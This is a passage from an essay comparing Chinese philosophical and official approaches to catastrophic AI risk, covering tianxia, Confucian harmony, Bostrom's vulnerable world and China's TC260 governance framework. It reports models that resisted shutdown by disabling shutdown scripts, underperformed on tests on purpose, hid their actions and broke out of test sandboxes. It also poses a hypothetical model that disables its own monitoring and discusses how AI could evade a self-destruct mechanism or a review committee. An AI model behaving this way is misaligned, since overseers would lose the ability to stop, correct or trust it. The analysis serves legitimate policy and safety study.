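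Some of the speakers in Shanghai were skeptical about superintelligence. Liu Yongmou of Renmin University called research on it a "dangerous fantasy" and dismissed human-level AI as a marketing ploy. Young E. Rhee of Dongguk University argued that goals grow out of lived experience, so a superintelligence would remain bound by its material conditions. Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who moderated the forum, disagreed and presented a report that treated superintelligence as a real and approaching problem. Liu was one of the report's co-publishers.

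### The Gödel bomb and machines that treat humans as ends

That report, which Yang (2025) summarizes in *ASI*, lists "Gödel bombs" among the philosophical responses to superintelligence. They are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who used a self-referential statement to prove that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. A bomb that goes off when a machine starts to alter its own rules would presumably exploit the same kind of self-reference.

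Yang's later article, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), describes the Gödel bomb as a thought experiment that its proposer has abandoned. The abstract doesn't name the proposer or give the reason. The proposer is most likely Zhao, whose self-destruct mechanism matches the description. In a recommendation for Yang's 2026 book, printed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Zhao warned that all the response strategies "may prove ineffective". This suggests that he had lost confidence in technical fixes, but it doesn't prove that he proposed the bomb or explain what was wrong with it.

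The bomb has obvious weaknesses. A machine that may not edit itself could write a new program without the bomb, or persuade an engineer to remove it. A machine that does harm while following its original rules would never set it off. The bomb would also have to distinguish forbidden changes from ordinary learning, since an AI that learns on the job is always changing itself. And a company in a race has a reason to leave the bomb out, so somebody must make every developer install it, which is why Zhao's political condition is needed.

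Yang's alternative is a machine that treats humans as ends, an idea from Kant's ethics. It would voluntarily obey an order to shut down, without trying to talk people out of it or copying itself elsewhere to survive. Yang grants that one rival approach, in which people align systems smarter than themselves, has a solid logical foundation, but he finds it paradoxical to expect the weak to defeat the strong. His own proposal has the same difficulty, because people weaker than the machine would have to instill the principle and check that it has taken hold.

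The principle may also conflict with the obedience Yang wants from the machine. If a hospital's patients depended on the machine, or a dictator ordered its shutdown to silence critics, a machine that really treated humans as ends might conclude that it should stay on. If it must obey regardless, then obedience is its supreme principle and the Kantian language adds little. Zhao's view implies a further objection, since Yang wants to give the machine the kind of human value that Zhao thinks would be most dangerous for it to learn.

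Yang's account of the danger is better than his remedy. In the book, he and his research team argue that the greatest threat comes from a machine's "autonomous logic" rather than from malevolence. They add that even an aligned machine could cause a "civilizational reset" if it pursued human goals without limit. This account keeps Zhao's concern about machines that escape human direction, but it does not depend on the machines being conscious.

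### Whether competitors will restrain themselves

Zhao's pessimism about competition has some support. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou (2025)* describes a speech at Alibaba's annual conference that Eddie Wu devoted entirely to superintelligence. Wu said that human-level AI was nearly certain and would be only the beginning, followed by systems that surpass humans and improve themselves. Self-improvement is close to the ability Zhao fears most, and one of China's largest companies was presenting it as a goal.

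In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, observes that experts at one conference after another agree on the dangers of AI while states go on competing to develop it. Dong argues that this happens because defining AI risk has itself become a contest, in which countries and companies promote the account that suits their interests. For example, a company with a strong closed model has an incentive to emphasize the dangers of models that anyone can download.

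But Zhao's argument works only if competition between states would defeat every remedy short of a world authority, and the fact that states compete today doesn't show that. Competition might defeat those remedies if states are in the prisoner's dilemma that Roussel and colleagues describe, because only an outside penalty or reward would then stop them from racing. If they are instead in a trust dilemma, they need credible information about each other, which is much easier to provide than a government above them.

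The word "only" in Zhao's last premise is therefore too strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at least as worried as he is. In a Chinese-language summary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Ma reports that they expect superintelligence to lead by default to human extinction. Yet they call for a treaty to halt the race to build it, which sovereign states could sign without creating a tianxia system. The treaty would have to bind everyone able to build superintelligence, but it need not cover the whole world as long as only a few companies in a few countries can do so. If superintelligence became cheap enough for thousands of groups to build, Zhao's argument for a global authority would be much stronger.

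### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, starts from this problem of easy destruction. In *弱势世界假设*, a Chinese translation of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2018) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven, some of the world's billions of people would have done it.

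Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to stop individuals before they act, the world has limited ability to solve problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that someone will always want to do harm. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, he thinks a general solution would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

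Bostrom and Zhao both think that separate states cannot manage some dangers, however sensibly each behaves. Both also want to act before a disaster, because afterward there may be nobody left to learn from it. But the threat in Bostrom's main example is a person with a cheap weapon, while in Zhao's it is a new kind of being. Bostrom's argument is more robust because it doesn't depend on a theory of machine consciousness. It also covers engineered diseases and other inventions unrelated to AI.

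They also disagree about human motives. Zhao hopes that relational rationality, his rule of reducing hostility before seeking gain, will make people and states less inclined to harm each other. Bostrom doubts that improving motives can be enough when a few people who remain hostile could each destroy a city. Changing the motives of a few leaders might help a great deal if only governments could afford to build a superintelligence, but it would hardly help if anyone could make a bomb from sand.

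Bostrom and Zhao differ most sharply on surveillance and coercion. Bostrom imagines an extreme system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when they see someone building a weapon. He presents it to show how far prevention might have to go, and he recognizes that a tyrant could readily use it. Zhao's global authority would also have to find out what people were doing and stop some of them, but he doesn't say how it would do either. That omission may be part of why tianxia sounds gentler than Bostrom's system.

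Zhao's system has trouble with a state that refuses to join. Suppose 190 countries accept it and one builds a superintelligence alone. Forcing that country to stop would break Zhao's revised golden rule, but leaving it alone would mean the system has an outsider and the world is still in danger. Zhao could make an exception for threats to everyone's existence, since he puts survival before everything else. He would then have to explain who declares such a threat, and it would be unclear how much his system still differed from Bostrom's.

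### What has to come first

Zhao's writings on AI do not fit well with what he said in 2024, when he made a tianxia system depend on advances in AI and a new energy source such as nuclear fusion. In his writings on AI, he argues that superintelligence is safe only if abundant energy and a tianxia system already exist. AI would therefore have to advance before there is a tianxia system to make that advance safe.

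Zhao's belief about consciousness offers a way out. If unconscious AI is harmless however capable it becomes, people can use it to develop fusion and help run a world system, then use that system to prevent anyone from building a conscious machine. This order is consistent, but if capability alone can be dangerous, an AI able to do all this may already be the kind of machine the system was meant to control. Even on his own view, everyone would have to refrain from building conscious AI until the system was in place, yet he argues that competing states and companies will not restrain themselves.

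Institutions with a narrower task could serve for some of that time. An agreement among the leading AI states to limit the most dangerous systems could be an early part of the layer Zhao wants above nation-states, and it would require no world currency or fusion reactor. It would intrude somewhat on domestic affairs, since someone would have to inspect developers inside their own countries. It would also leave other countries free to catch up, so it could only delay the danger.

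*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report that Fudan released at the World AI Conference, considers the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue insufficient. Yang and colleagues argue that international law lacks effective sanctions and that the technology may change several times before governments conclude a convention on it.

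Yang and colleagues propose "intelligent contracts" between humans and AI systems. When an AI met a moral conflict it could not resolve, such as one between the duties to save a life and to protect privacy, it would suspend the decision and explain the conflict in ordinary language. A committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with some public participation, would rule on it, and the ruling would become a new rule for the system. They plan regional pilots after six months and global expansion between eighteen months and three years, which is far quicker than waiting for a tianxia system.

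This might work well for an AI that is honest about its conflicts, but it offers little protection against a deceptive one because the committee hears only about the cases that the software flags. Yang and colleagues would also give a superintelligence the same vote as a human when the parties revise the contract. They argue that a machine would have no reason to obey people much weaker than itself, but it is unclear why it would accept being outvoted by them either. They also list self-replication among the risks of superintelligence, and a machine that copied itself enough times might eventually hold a majority of the votes.

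Yang and colleagues' best contribution to the timing problem is a story from the *Han Feizi*, a Legalist classic. The physician Bian Que tells a duke that he has a minor skin illness. The duke denies it and refuses treatment, and the illness moves into his muscles and then his stomach. When it reaches the marrow, Bian Que flees, because nothing more can be done. Yang and colleagues conclude that governments should match their measures to the stage a risk has reached and begin while it is small. Applied to AI, the lesson favors a modest agreement now over a perfect authority that arrives too late. Dong also accepts untidy arrangements, and regards competing approaches to governance as a way of learning under uncertainty that could lead to closer coordination.

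### The danger of a world authority

A world authority could itself become a catastrophe. If it turned into a tyranny, it might permanently ruin humanity's prospects, even if everyone survived. Past tyrannies had neighbors that defeated them, sheltered their exiles or showed their subjects another way to live. A world tyranny would have no neighbors, and with advanced AI it could watch everyone and depend less on soldiers who might refuse orders. Kant, whose theory of peace Zhao long trusted, preferred a federation of free states because he feared that a single universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

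A well-meaning authority could also impose the same mistake on every country. If it approved an unsafe design, no country would have a different policy that could reveal the error. Yang and colleagues imagine a related danger, in which humanity locks up a superintelligence and then discovers that "the cage itself has become ASI". An authority that relied on AI to police AI would run that risk.

Comparing a world authority only with an unrestrained race makes the authority look better than it should. Nobody knows the real figures, but invented ones can illustrate the problem. Roussel and colleagues assign a race a 15% chance of catastrophe. Suppose a world authority would cut that to 5%, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe. The authority is then an improvement on the race only if its chance of becoming tyrannical is below about 10%. But if a limited treaty would cut the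 danger from AI to 8% and carry a 1% risk of tyranny, the authority is better than the treaty only if its own risk of tyranny is below about 4%.

Zhao has his own reasons to worry about a world authority, since he distrusts political authority and thinks morality depends on everyone being weak. A world authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project would be much stronger than any government so far, especially if it kept a superintelligence for its own use. The people who ran it would no longer have the reason for restraint that Zhao's theory depends on.

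## Harmony and the place of humans among other beings

Confucian writers on harmony place more hope in people who depend on one another, and can therefore correct one another, than in a world authority that would restrain dangerous projects from above. The Chinese word for harmony, *he*, means an order in which different things adjust to and complete one another, whereas the English word suggests that everyone gets along. The classical texts contrast *he* with sameness (*tong*).

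### The soup and the minister

The best-known explanation of the contrast between harmony and conformity is a conversation in the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle. Frog in Well's *Like mixing water with water* (2009) includes a translation of the conversation. The ruler of the state of Qi said that only one courtier, Liangqiu Ju, was in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replied that Ju merely conformed.

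Yan Ying compared harmony to a stew. The cook combines fish and meat with water, salt and plum vinegar, adds whatever is lacking and tones down whatever is too strong. A good minister does the same with the ruler's decisions, pointing out any faults in the plans the ruler approves and any merits in the plans he rejects. Ju approved whatever the ruler approved. Yan Ying compared this to seasoning water with more water, which nobody would want to eat.

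Confucius used the contrast to judge character. In Analects 13.23 he says that the *junzi*, the morally refined person, harmonizes without seeking sameness, while the petty person seeks sameness without harmonizing. Neither passage concerns relations between states, and Yan Ying assumes that the ruler makes the final decision.

### Agreement, obedience and balance of power

The philosopher Chenyang Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, describes harmony as a process that continues only as long as the parties remain different and keep adjusting to each other. Each party limits the others but also gives them room to flourish. This can happen within a person, a family or a state, among all peoples, or between humans and nature. There is no fixed order beforehand for the parties to fit into. In later work, summarized in Di Toro's *The Morally Noble Person is not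 a Tool* (2026), Li contrasts this with Plato's harmony, whose structure is set in advance.

Harmony in this sense doesn't require agreement. Two engineers who argue about whether a model is safe are in harmony if their objections improve each other's work. If they agree only to avoid trouble, they have sameness rather than harmony. Harmony also differs from obedience, since Yan Ying served his ruler by contradicting him.

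A balance of power resembles harmony in that both involve different parties that limit one another. But each side in a balance of power would usually be happier if the other disappeared, whereas harmony suffers when it loses a part, as a soup does without salt. *Tension and harmony*, a comment on a later book by Li, notes that he rejects the view of harmony as static conformity and the view of it as well-disguised conflict. So Li would not call it harmony if the United States and China avoided a clash over AI only because each feared the other. He also regards monopoly and hegemony as contrary to the spirit of harmony, which would count against any state that tried to win a race to superintelligence.

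### Heaven, earth and humanity

Confucians extend harmony beyond human society. According to the *Zhongyong*, or Doctrine of the Mean, people who fully develop their own nature and that of other things can help heaven and earth nourish life, and so form a triad with them. Song cites this triad as evidence of non-anthropocentrism, the view that humans do not hold the supreme place among beings, and finds the same view in Daoism and Buddhism. Song also thinks this view helps explain why there has been less panic about AI in China.

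The Confucian evidence is weaker than Song suggests. In *Confucian Environmental Ethics, Climate Engineering and the “Playing God” Argument*, Wong points out that Confucians credit only humans with moral capacities. Nature can fail, and then people have to step in. Mencius praises the sage Yu for draining a great flood and driving the reptiles into the marshes so that people could live on the plains.

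The early Confucian Xunzi called humans the most precious beings under heaven. Hans-Georg Moeller uses the phrase "human supremacy" for the early Confucian view, in the title of an article in *Humanism, Post-Humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective*. Confucians see humans as part of nature but give them a leading role within it.

The role of humans in the triad of heaven, earth and humanity provides a reason to prevent human extinction that doesn't rest on human interests alone. If humans died out, the triad would lose its only member able to make moral decisions. The argument would weaken if machines could take over that role.

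Daoists come closer to Song's description. In the *Daodejing*, Laozi teaches that humans follow the earth, the earth follows heaven, heaven follows the dao, and the dao follows *ziran*, or spontaneity. Li reports that Daoists complain that Confucians try too hard to produce harmony when they should let things be. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a disciple of Confucius meets a gardener carrying water from a well in a jar and recommends a machine that would water a hundred plots a day. The gardener replies that he knows about such machines but would be ashamed to use one, because ingenious devices lead to scheming minds.

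A Daoist might therefore ask whether a powerful AI needs to exist before asking how to make it safe. Song reasons that AI is not a natural development, so people should guide it, and sometimes suppress it, out of respect for natural ways of life. This view is stricter than the usual calls to live in harmony with machines, but it is hard to apply, since vaccines are not natural either and few people would suppress them for that reason.

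Buddhists extend moral concern to all sentient beings. Di Toro reports that Song proposes harmony and compassion as basic values for AI ethics, where compassion means a sense of connection with others who suffer, without condescension. By this standard, a disaster that killed most animals would be a catastrophe even if every human survived. If a machine could suffer, its makers would owe it compassion too, which might make it harder to justify switching it off. The principle cannot settle whether any machine is sentient, so it leaves open whether this duty applies.

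### Roles and the character of the builders

Engineers often try to make machines ethical by giving them general rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Seok (2024) objects in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* that rules conflict with one another and fail in exceptional cases. The Confucian alternative starts from roles, and Seok cites Zhu and colleagues, who hold that a morally competent robot fulfills the responsibilities that come with its role and relationships. A robot nurse, for example, might owe a patient confidentiality that a robot receptionist would not. Seok criticizes present-day chatbots for treating users anonymously, without regard to any particular relationship.

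Other Confucians doubt that a machine can have roles in the full sense. Confucius said that the *junzi* is not a vessel, meaning a mere tool with a limited use, and a machine looks very much like a tool. The philosopher Sor-hoon Tan argues that AI lacks the human relationships in which people acquire virtue.

Yan Ying's conversation suggests that an AI could serve as a critic of its user's plans without being a full moral agent. A chatbot that praises every plan behaves like Liangqiu Ju, and a better one would point out the faults. This raises a difficulty for Yang Qingfeng's proposal of a machine that accepts shutdown without arguing, because a machine modeled on Yan Ying would voice any objections first. It would still have to obey, since Yan Ying corrected his ruler but did not take over the government.

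Roles also create duties for the people who build AI, and these duties can conflict. An engineer owes loyalty to an employer, care to a family that depends on the salary, and honesty to a public that may be in danger. Confucians rely on good character to decide between these duties, which is one reason they care so much about self-cultivation. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers think humans "may be the crux of the problem", because people who do not examine themselves cannot create morally sound AI. Song calls human introspection a "first order priority" in lecture slides for the University of Tokyo.

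Wong shows how demanding this requirement could be, since the *Zhongyong* allows only deeply virtuous people to assist heaven and earth. Such people are rare, so Wong doubts that Confucians would in practice agree to engineer the climate. The same reasoning would let hardly anyone build a superintelligence. But somebody must judge who is virtuous, and the founder of an AI company may sincerely believe that they qualify. Good character also does not prevent technical failures, as researchers with no ill intent found when their agent learned to seek the coin's old position.

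Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, would also limit the reach of ethics. In a talk summarized in the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, Chen argued that AI research is usually value-neutral but its applications are not, so the two need different regulation. That division may be reasonable for a recruitment program, which harms nobody until a company uses it, but it would be dangerous for a model that could escape human control while researchers were still testing it.

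### Seventeen thinkers on AI

Song edited *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a collection in which scholars of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism discuss AI with scientists. It grew out of meetings that the Berggruen Institute began in 2017. At a workshop at Peking University, philosophers worried that great powers would dominate AI. The institute's report on the workshop, *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, treated it as a fact that AI could not yet threaten human existence. The institute's listing for *Intelligence and Wisdom* names the 17 contributors to the Chinese edition, which came out in March 2020. Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* gives the contents of a later English edition.

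Zhao Tingyang, who is among the more worried thinkers, writes in his essay that the infinite advancement of technology may be "a dangerous gamble". According to Di Toro, the Confucian scholar Gan Chunsong holds that people learn to live in society through the joys and frustrations they share with a teacher, so they lose something essential if AI systems take over the teaching.

Li is far more relaxed. In his essay on "the end of humanity", he predicts that humans will lose their special status, not that they will die out, and he thinks they could learn from this loss that they were never so distinctive. He sees an advantage in the Confucian doctrine of graded love, under which people owe most to their family, less to other people and less again to things. A Confucian could therefore accept an AI as a moral agent without treating it as a full equal. Yao Zhongqiu's essay has an even friendlier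 title, which in Chinese reads roughly "Artificial intelligence is my companion" and adapts a line by the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai about all things being his companions.

The Daoist contributors disagree. Robin Wang argues that a machine cannot grasp *ziran* or flow like the dao, though it might learn to respond better to the unexpected. In a later essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026), Wang discusses the *Daodejing*'s line that the bright dao appears dim, and concludes that true clarity "does not dazzle but withdraws". Gai Fei finds Daoism more hospitable to machines and, according to Big Think, disputes the common impression that Daoists are biased toward organic things. But early thinkers in the traditions that Song invokes often criticized machines, as Zhuangzi's gardener did.

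According to Song, Chinese philosophers commonly doubt that machines will surpass humans. Robin Wang offers one reason for this doubt, arguing that computation cannot capture the human ability to flow like the dao. Even if this is correct, it offers little reassurance about safety, since an AI agent without that ability can still break into a computer network. The Chinese edition also appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what its contributors believe now.

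### Harmony in the government's AI principles

In June 2019 an expert committee set up by China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Under the first, "harmony and friendliness" (*hexie youhao*), AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote harmony between humans and machines. The principle supplements these aims with a ban on malicious use.

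The committee used the phrase again in its Ethical Norms of 2021, which call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness" and for self-reflection and self-discipline by people working on AI. Di Toro sees clear references to Confucian thought in this language. That is plausible, but the committee could have taken "harmony" from a more recent source without having Confucius in mind. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, began promoting a "harmonious society" in 2004, as Di Toro also notes, and officials used the slogan for years.

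The Norms call for AI to be "people-centered" and hold humans ultimately responsible, so they do not show that the government has adopted non-anthropocentrism either. A Confucian could accept both requirements, but they are harder to reconcile with the Buddhist belief that all sentient beings are equal.

Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has taken the idea of human-machine harmony further than the official documents do. His essay in Song's collection proposes a harmonious society of humans and AI. In later work, he and his colleagues describe a symbiotic society in which humans and AI adapt to each other. They want AI to develop a sense of itself and of others, and from that the empathy to care about human well-being. Humans would keep the power to make final decisions. The researchers hope that a machine with good motives will remain safe even when people can no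 longer supervise everything it does.

Symbiosis works best when each partner needs the other. People might come to depend on a superintelligence for medicine, energy and much else, but it is unclear what it would need from them. If it needed nothing, the symbiosis would depend entirely on its empathy, and people would have to find out whether that empathy was real or a convincing performance. Zeng does not assume that all will go well. He has warned about small deviations from human values and supported public appeals for limits on advanced AI.

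### A dangerous model with a rival close behind

Suppose a lab's new model switches off the software monitoring it during testing. A rival lab is two months behind. A partner company has shared data and engineers with the lab for years and has built its next product around the model. If the lab stops, the partnership will break up.

Harmony fairly clearly requires the lab to tell its partner what the tests found, because a relationship that survives only through silence is mere sameness. In a passage that Li translates, Xunzi similarly says that to harmonize with others by goodness is reasonable accommodation, but to harmonize with them "by wickedness is fawning". The engineer who ran the tests likewise has to contradict a director who wants to go ahead. The value of the partnership is a reason to break the news with care and to look for another product the two companies could build, but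 it doesn't justify hiding the danger.

It is less clear whether the lab must stop. Wong takes harmony to involve rejecting an absolutist view of what is right and weighing all the considerations in a concrete situation. Wong draws on Yu Kam-por, who describes harmony as accepting what is acceptable in a bad proposal and rejecting what is objectionable in a good one. Wong also cites Cheung Tak-sing and colleagues, who describe it as a search for the best point of balance between extremes. A lab that followed this advice might keep its model off the internet, offer the partner a weaker version and share its findings with the rival.

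These may be sensible measures, but looking for a point between extremes can go badly wrong when one extreme is a disaster. Releasing a model to a thousand customers falls between releasing it to everyone and not releasing it at all, but it may be just as dangerous as releasing it to everyone if the model can copy itself. A rival's behavior also affects what looks moderate. If a rival plans to release its own model without any tests, releasing this one after a week of tests will seem prudent.

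Wong's own test for climate engineering is stricter than seeking a middle course. It requires each party to fulfill its role without dominating the others, so a scheme may be acceptable if it supports the climate system but not if it replaces it. Applied to AI, the test would permit a model that helps people make decisions but not one that disables the people overseeing it. On the facts given, the lab should not release the model.

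That verdict is firm, but it depends on the facts of this one case. The tests might be misleading, and the director may claim that the chance of real danger is only 2%. The lab would then be weighing considerations again, and it could not use the idea of harmony to decide whether 2% is too high.

Li's account of harmony as a process of continual rebalancing might support a firmer limit. A cook who adds too much salt can add water, but nobody can make adjustments after human extinction. Anyone who values the process therefore has a special reason to refuse any act that could end it. This supports a strong presumption against risking extinction, but it still doesn't set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and it applies to less severe disasters only if people could not recover from them.

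If the lab stops and its rival carries on, the danger may still arrive two months later. Wong adds that Confucians would address the human failings behind a problem as well as its physical effects. In this case, that means addressing the race itself. The lab would have a duty to propose to the rival that both stop, but harmony offers no way to compel the rival if it refuses.

A prohibition announced in advance couldn't compel the rival either, but it would make agreement easier. Two labs could promise never to release a model that has disabled its own monitoring, and inspectors could look for violations. They would have little way to tell whether a director had sincerely weighed every relationship involved.

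Confucians have a basis for such a rule in *li*, the rites that regulate conduct. In Analects 1.12, the disciple You Ruo calls harmony the most precious function of the rites, but warns that harmony will not work unless the rites regulate it. Di Toro reports that Li's writing on AI includes a proposal, based on Xunzi, for devising effective rules. A Confucian can therefore support a fixed prohibition, but the idea of harmony does not determine what should be prohibited.

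### Censorship, Legalism and the duty to remonstrate

The idea also has a bad political reputation. After Hu began promoting a harmonious society, Chinese internet users joked that censors had "harmonized" a post when they deleted it. Some wrote "river crab" instead, because the two Chinese terms sound almost the same. Li admits that Chinese rulers, ancient and modern, have often suppressed individuals in the name of social harmony. He also reports the liberal objection that balancing the individual against society ultimately sacrifices the individual.

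Harmony maintained by silencing dissent could make an AI catastrophe more likely. The first warning might come from a junior engineer whose results embarrass a company or a ministry. If officials treat it as a threat to social order, they may silence the engineer and leave the fault in the model. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be a new coronavirus.

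Critics often describe such government as Legalism in Confucian language. Dellios and Ferguson (2024), in *The Confucian Counsellor*, argue that AI "with Legalist characteristics" is gaining ground as a way to "harmonize" society artificially and control it. They contrast this with an AI counselor based on Confucian values, which would advise those who govern. A good counselor would be better than surveillance, but a government that censors criticism has little reason to adopt an AI that might criticize it.

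Li also reports a separate objection from the ancient Legalists, who thought harmony too idealistic a goal because they believed only rewards and punishments reliably produce order. They have a point about dangerous AI, because a law with heavy penalties can restrain a lab director who has no interest in self-cultivation, although it won't restrain a ruler who stands above the law.

The best Confucian reply to the charge of censorship is the duty to remonstrate, that is, to tell a superior that he is wrong. A ruler who silences critics is asking for the kind of agreement Liangqiu Ju gave the ruler of Qi, so by Yan Ying's standard censorship destroys harmony. This reply is a good defense of the idea of harmony, but it gives much less protection to the person who speaks up, because the classical minister had a duty to object but no power to overrule the ruler.

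In a story from *Za Shang* (Chinese Text Project), Duke Zhuang, an earlier ruler of Qi, was displeased with Yan Ying. While drinking, the duke summoned him and had musicians ask him in song why he had come. Yan Ying sat down on the ground, argued with the duke and then went home. An engineer who failed to persuade a lab director could also go home, but the lab would still release the model unless someone else had the power to stop it.

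## How Chinese official documents describe catastrophic AI risk

The Chinese party-state's most detailed account of how AI could go wrong is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and revises it every September. The 2024 version treated loss of control as a future danger and listed it last among the risks. By 2026 the framework described models that had refused to shut down. Xi Jinping also raised the subject that year, as did *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, which printed a warning about human survival.

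### Inherent, application and derivative risks

The catalogue in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had two classes of risk. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come from the way people use it. Version 2.0 added derivative risks (*yansheng* in Chinese), which are AI's wider effects on society. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar who explained the changes on CCTV's *News 1+1* (2026), gave employment and ethics as examples. English texts also translate *yansheng* as "secondary", and both translations appear in the contents list of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The classes in version 3.0 look like this:

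| Class | Source of the danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherent** | Defects in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities | Invented answers, poor alignment, poisoned training data |
| **Application** | Errors, misuse and attacks when people put AI to work | A hijacked agent, a robot that injures someone, automated cyberattacks |
| **Derivative** | AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI that escapes human control |

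A single accident can fall into all three classes. Suppose a model learns the wrong goal in training, an agent built on it breaks into another company's network, and nobody can switch it off. The faulty training is an inherent risk, the break-in is an application risk, and the loss of control is a derivative risk. The classes help a regulator divide the work, since the developer can fix the training while the company using the agent limits its permissions. But people responsible for only one class may not notice how a small flaw there can lead to a disaster in another.

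In both version 1.0 and version 3.0, TC260 also includes in the inherent class the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Few Western engineers would expect an American chip ban to appear in the same class as a model that makes things up, but TC260 uses *anquan* in its broad sense and counts the supply chain as part of the technology.

Not everyone in China uses these terms as TC260 does. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (Li Xinling, 2026), a newspaper report on a computing conference, describes a talk by Hu Xia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hu divided the risks of agents into inherent ones, such as hallucination, and derivative ones, in which people use agents for attacks or misuse them in high-risk fields. TC260 would call the second kind application risks. Xi's phrase in his Shanghai speech, which mentioned only "inherent and secondary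 risks", is therefore ambiguous. He may have meant the first and last of TC260's three classes, or he may have been dividing all AI risks in two, as Hu does.

### From a future danger to reported cases

Version 1.0 listed loss of control under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility. TC260 wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". To address ethical risks, it recommended that developers filter their training data for discrimination and that AI systems in government and critical infrastructure have emergency controls. Such controls might stop a runaway system inside a power company, but none of the technical measures dealt with an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

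Version 2.0 took the problem more seriously. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), it added an appendix on trustworthy AI that put loss of control at the top of its list. Humans were to keep the final decision at critical stages, and in "extreme situations" they could use circuit breakers or "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

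An off switch works only if the AI can't interfere with it. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after being ordered to stop, in some cases by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Other models recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into real systems to improve their scores, much as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. TC260 doesn't name the models or the companies.

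These cases appear under inherent risks, as examples of models behaving unexpectedly. This reclassification matters as much as the new examples. An AI seizing resources was classed in 2024 as a future ethical problem, but by 2026 obtaining them without permission was classed as a technical defect that developers should look for now. TC260 concludes that such behavior makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it and trust the results of its safety tests. Unreliable test results are a particular problem for China because its regulators rely on tests, which a model that hides its abilities may pass.

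In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimize on their own and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. TC260 says that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control, but it does not say that the trend will end badly. Alibaba's Eddie Wu had presented much the same process as the way to superintelligence, and Sheehan and Singer list Alibaba among the contributors to version 2.0.

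The principles changed in smaller ways. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In 2026 it added risks to "human survival and development". Version 1.0 had four principles, and version 3.0 adds a fifth on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which requires AI to always remain under human control. TC260 also wants people to "actively research" agreed norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks, which implies that nobody has agreed on such norms yet.

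### Knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

TC260 has warned about AI's role in weapons development since the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024. That version said AI could greatly reduce the skill that "non-experts" need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It proposed keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training and tracing how customers ultimately use AI systems.

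Sheehan and Singer quote a more detailed passage from version 2.0, which refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" in the same four areas. "Loss of control" is used loosely here, because the danger is that people will spread the knowledge, even if the AI obeys every instruction. TC260 was concerned that extremists and terrorists might obtain it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer regard the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI models are trained on knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

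The quoted remedy is again to exclude sensitive data from training. This doesn't address the danger very well, because a model that wasn't trained on a paper about nerve agents can still retrieve one and explain it to a terrorist. Tracing the customer's final use would help if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but a developer can't observe someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. TC260 notes in version 3.0 that users can also remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy.

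In a longer passage on cyberattacks in the same version, TC260 writes that AI lets attackers with little training carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defenses built on fixed rules may fail. It also describes attacks that nobody intends. An agent with a legitimate task may find that breaking into a system is the quickest way to complete it, then plan and carry out the break-in by itself. TC260 says that in serious cases such attacks could cause large-scale security incidents without any warning. These attacks have the usual results of misuse but the causes of loss of control, so a company would not prevent them by screening its users for criminals.

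### Agents and the grading of risk

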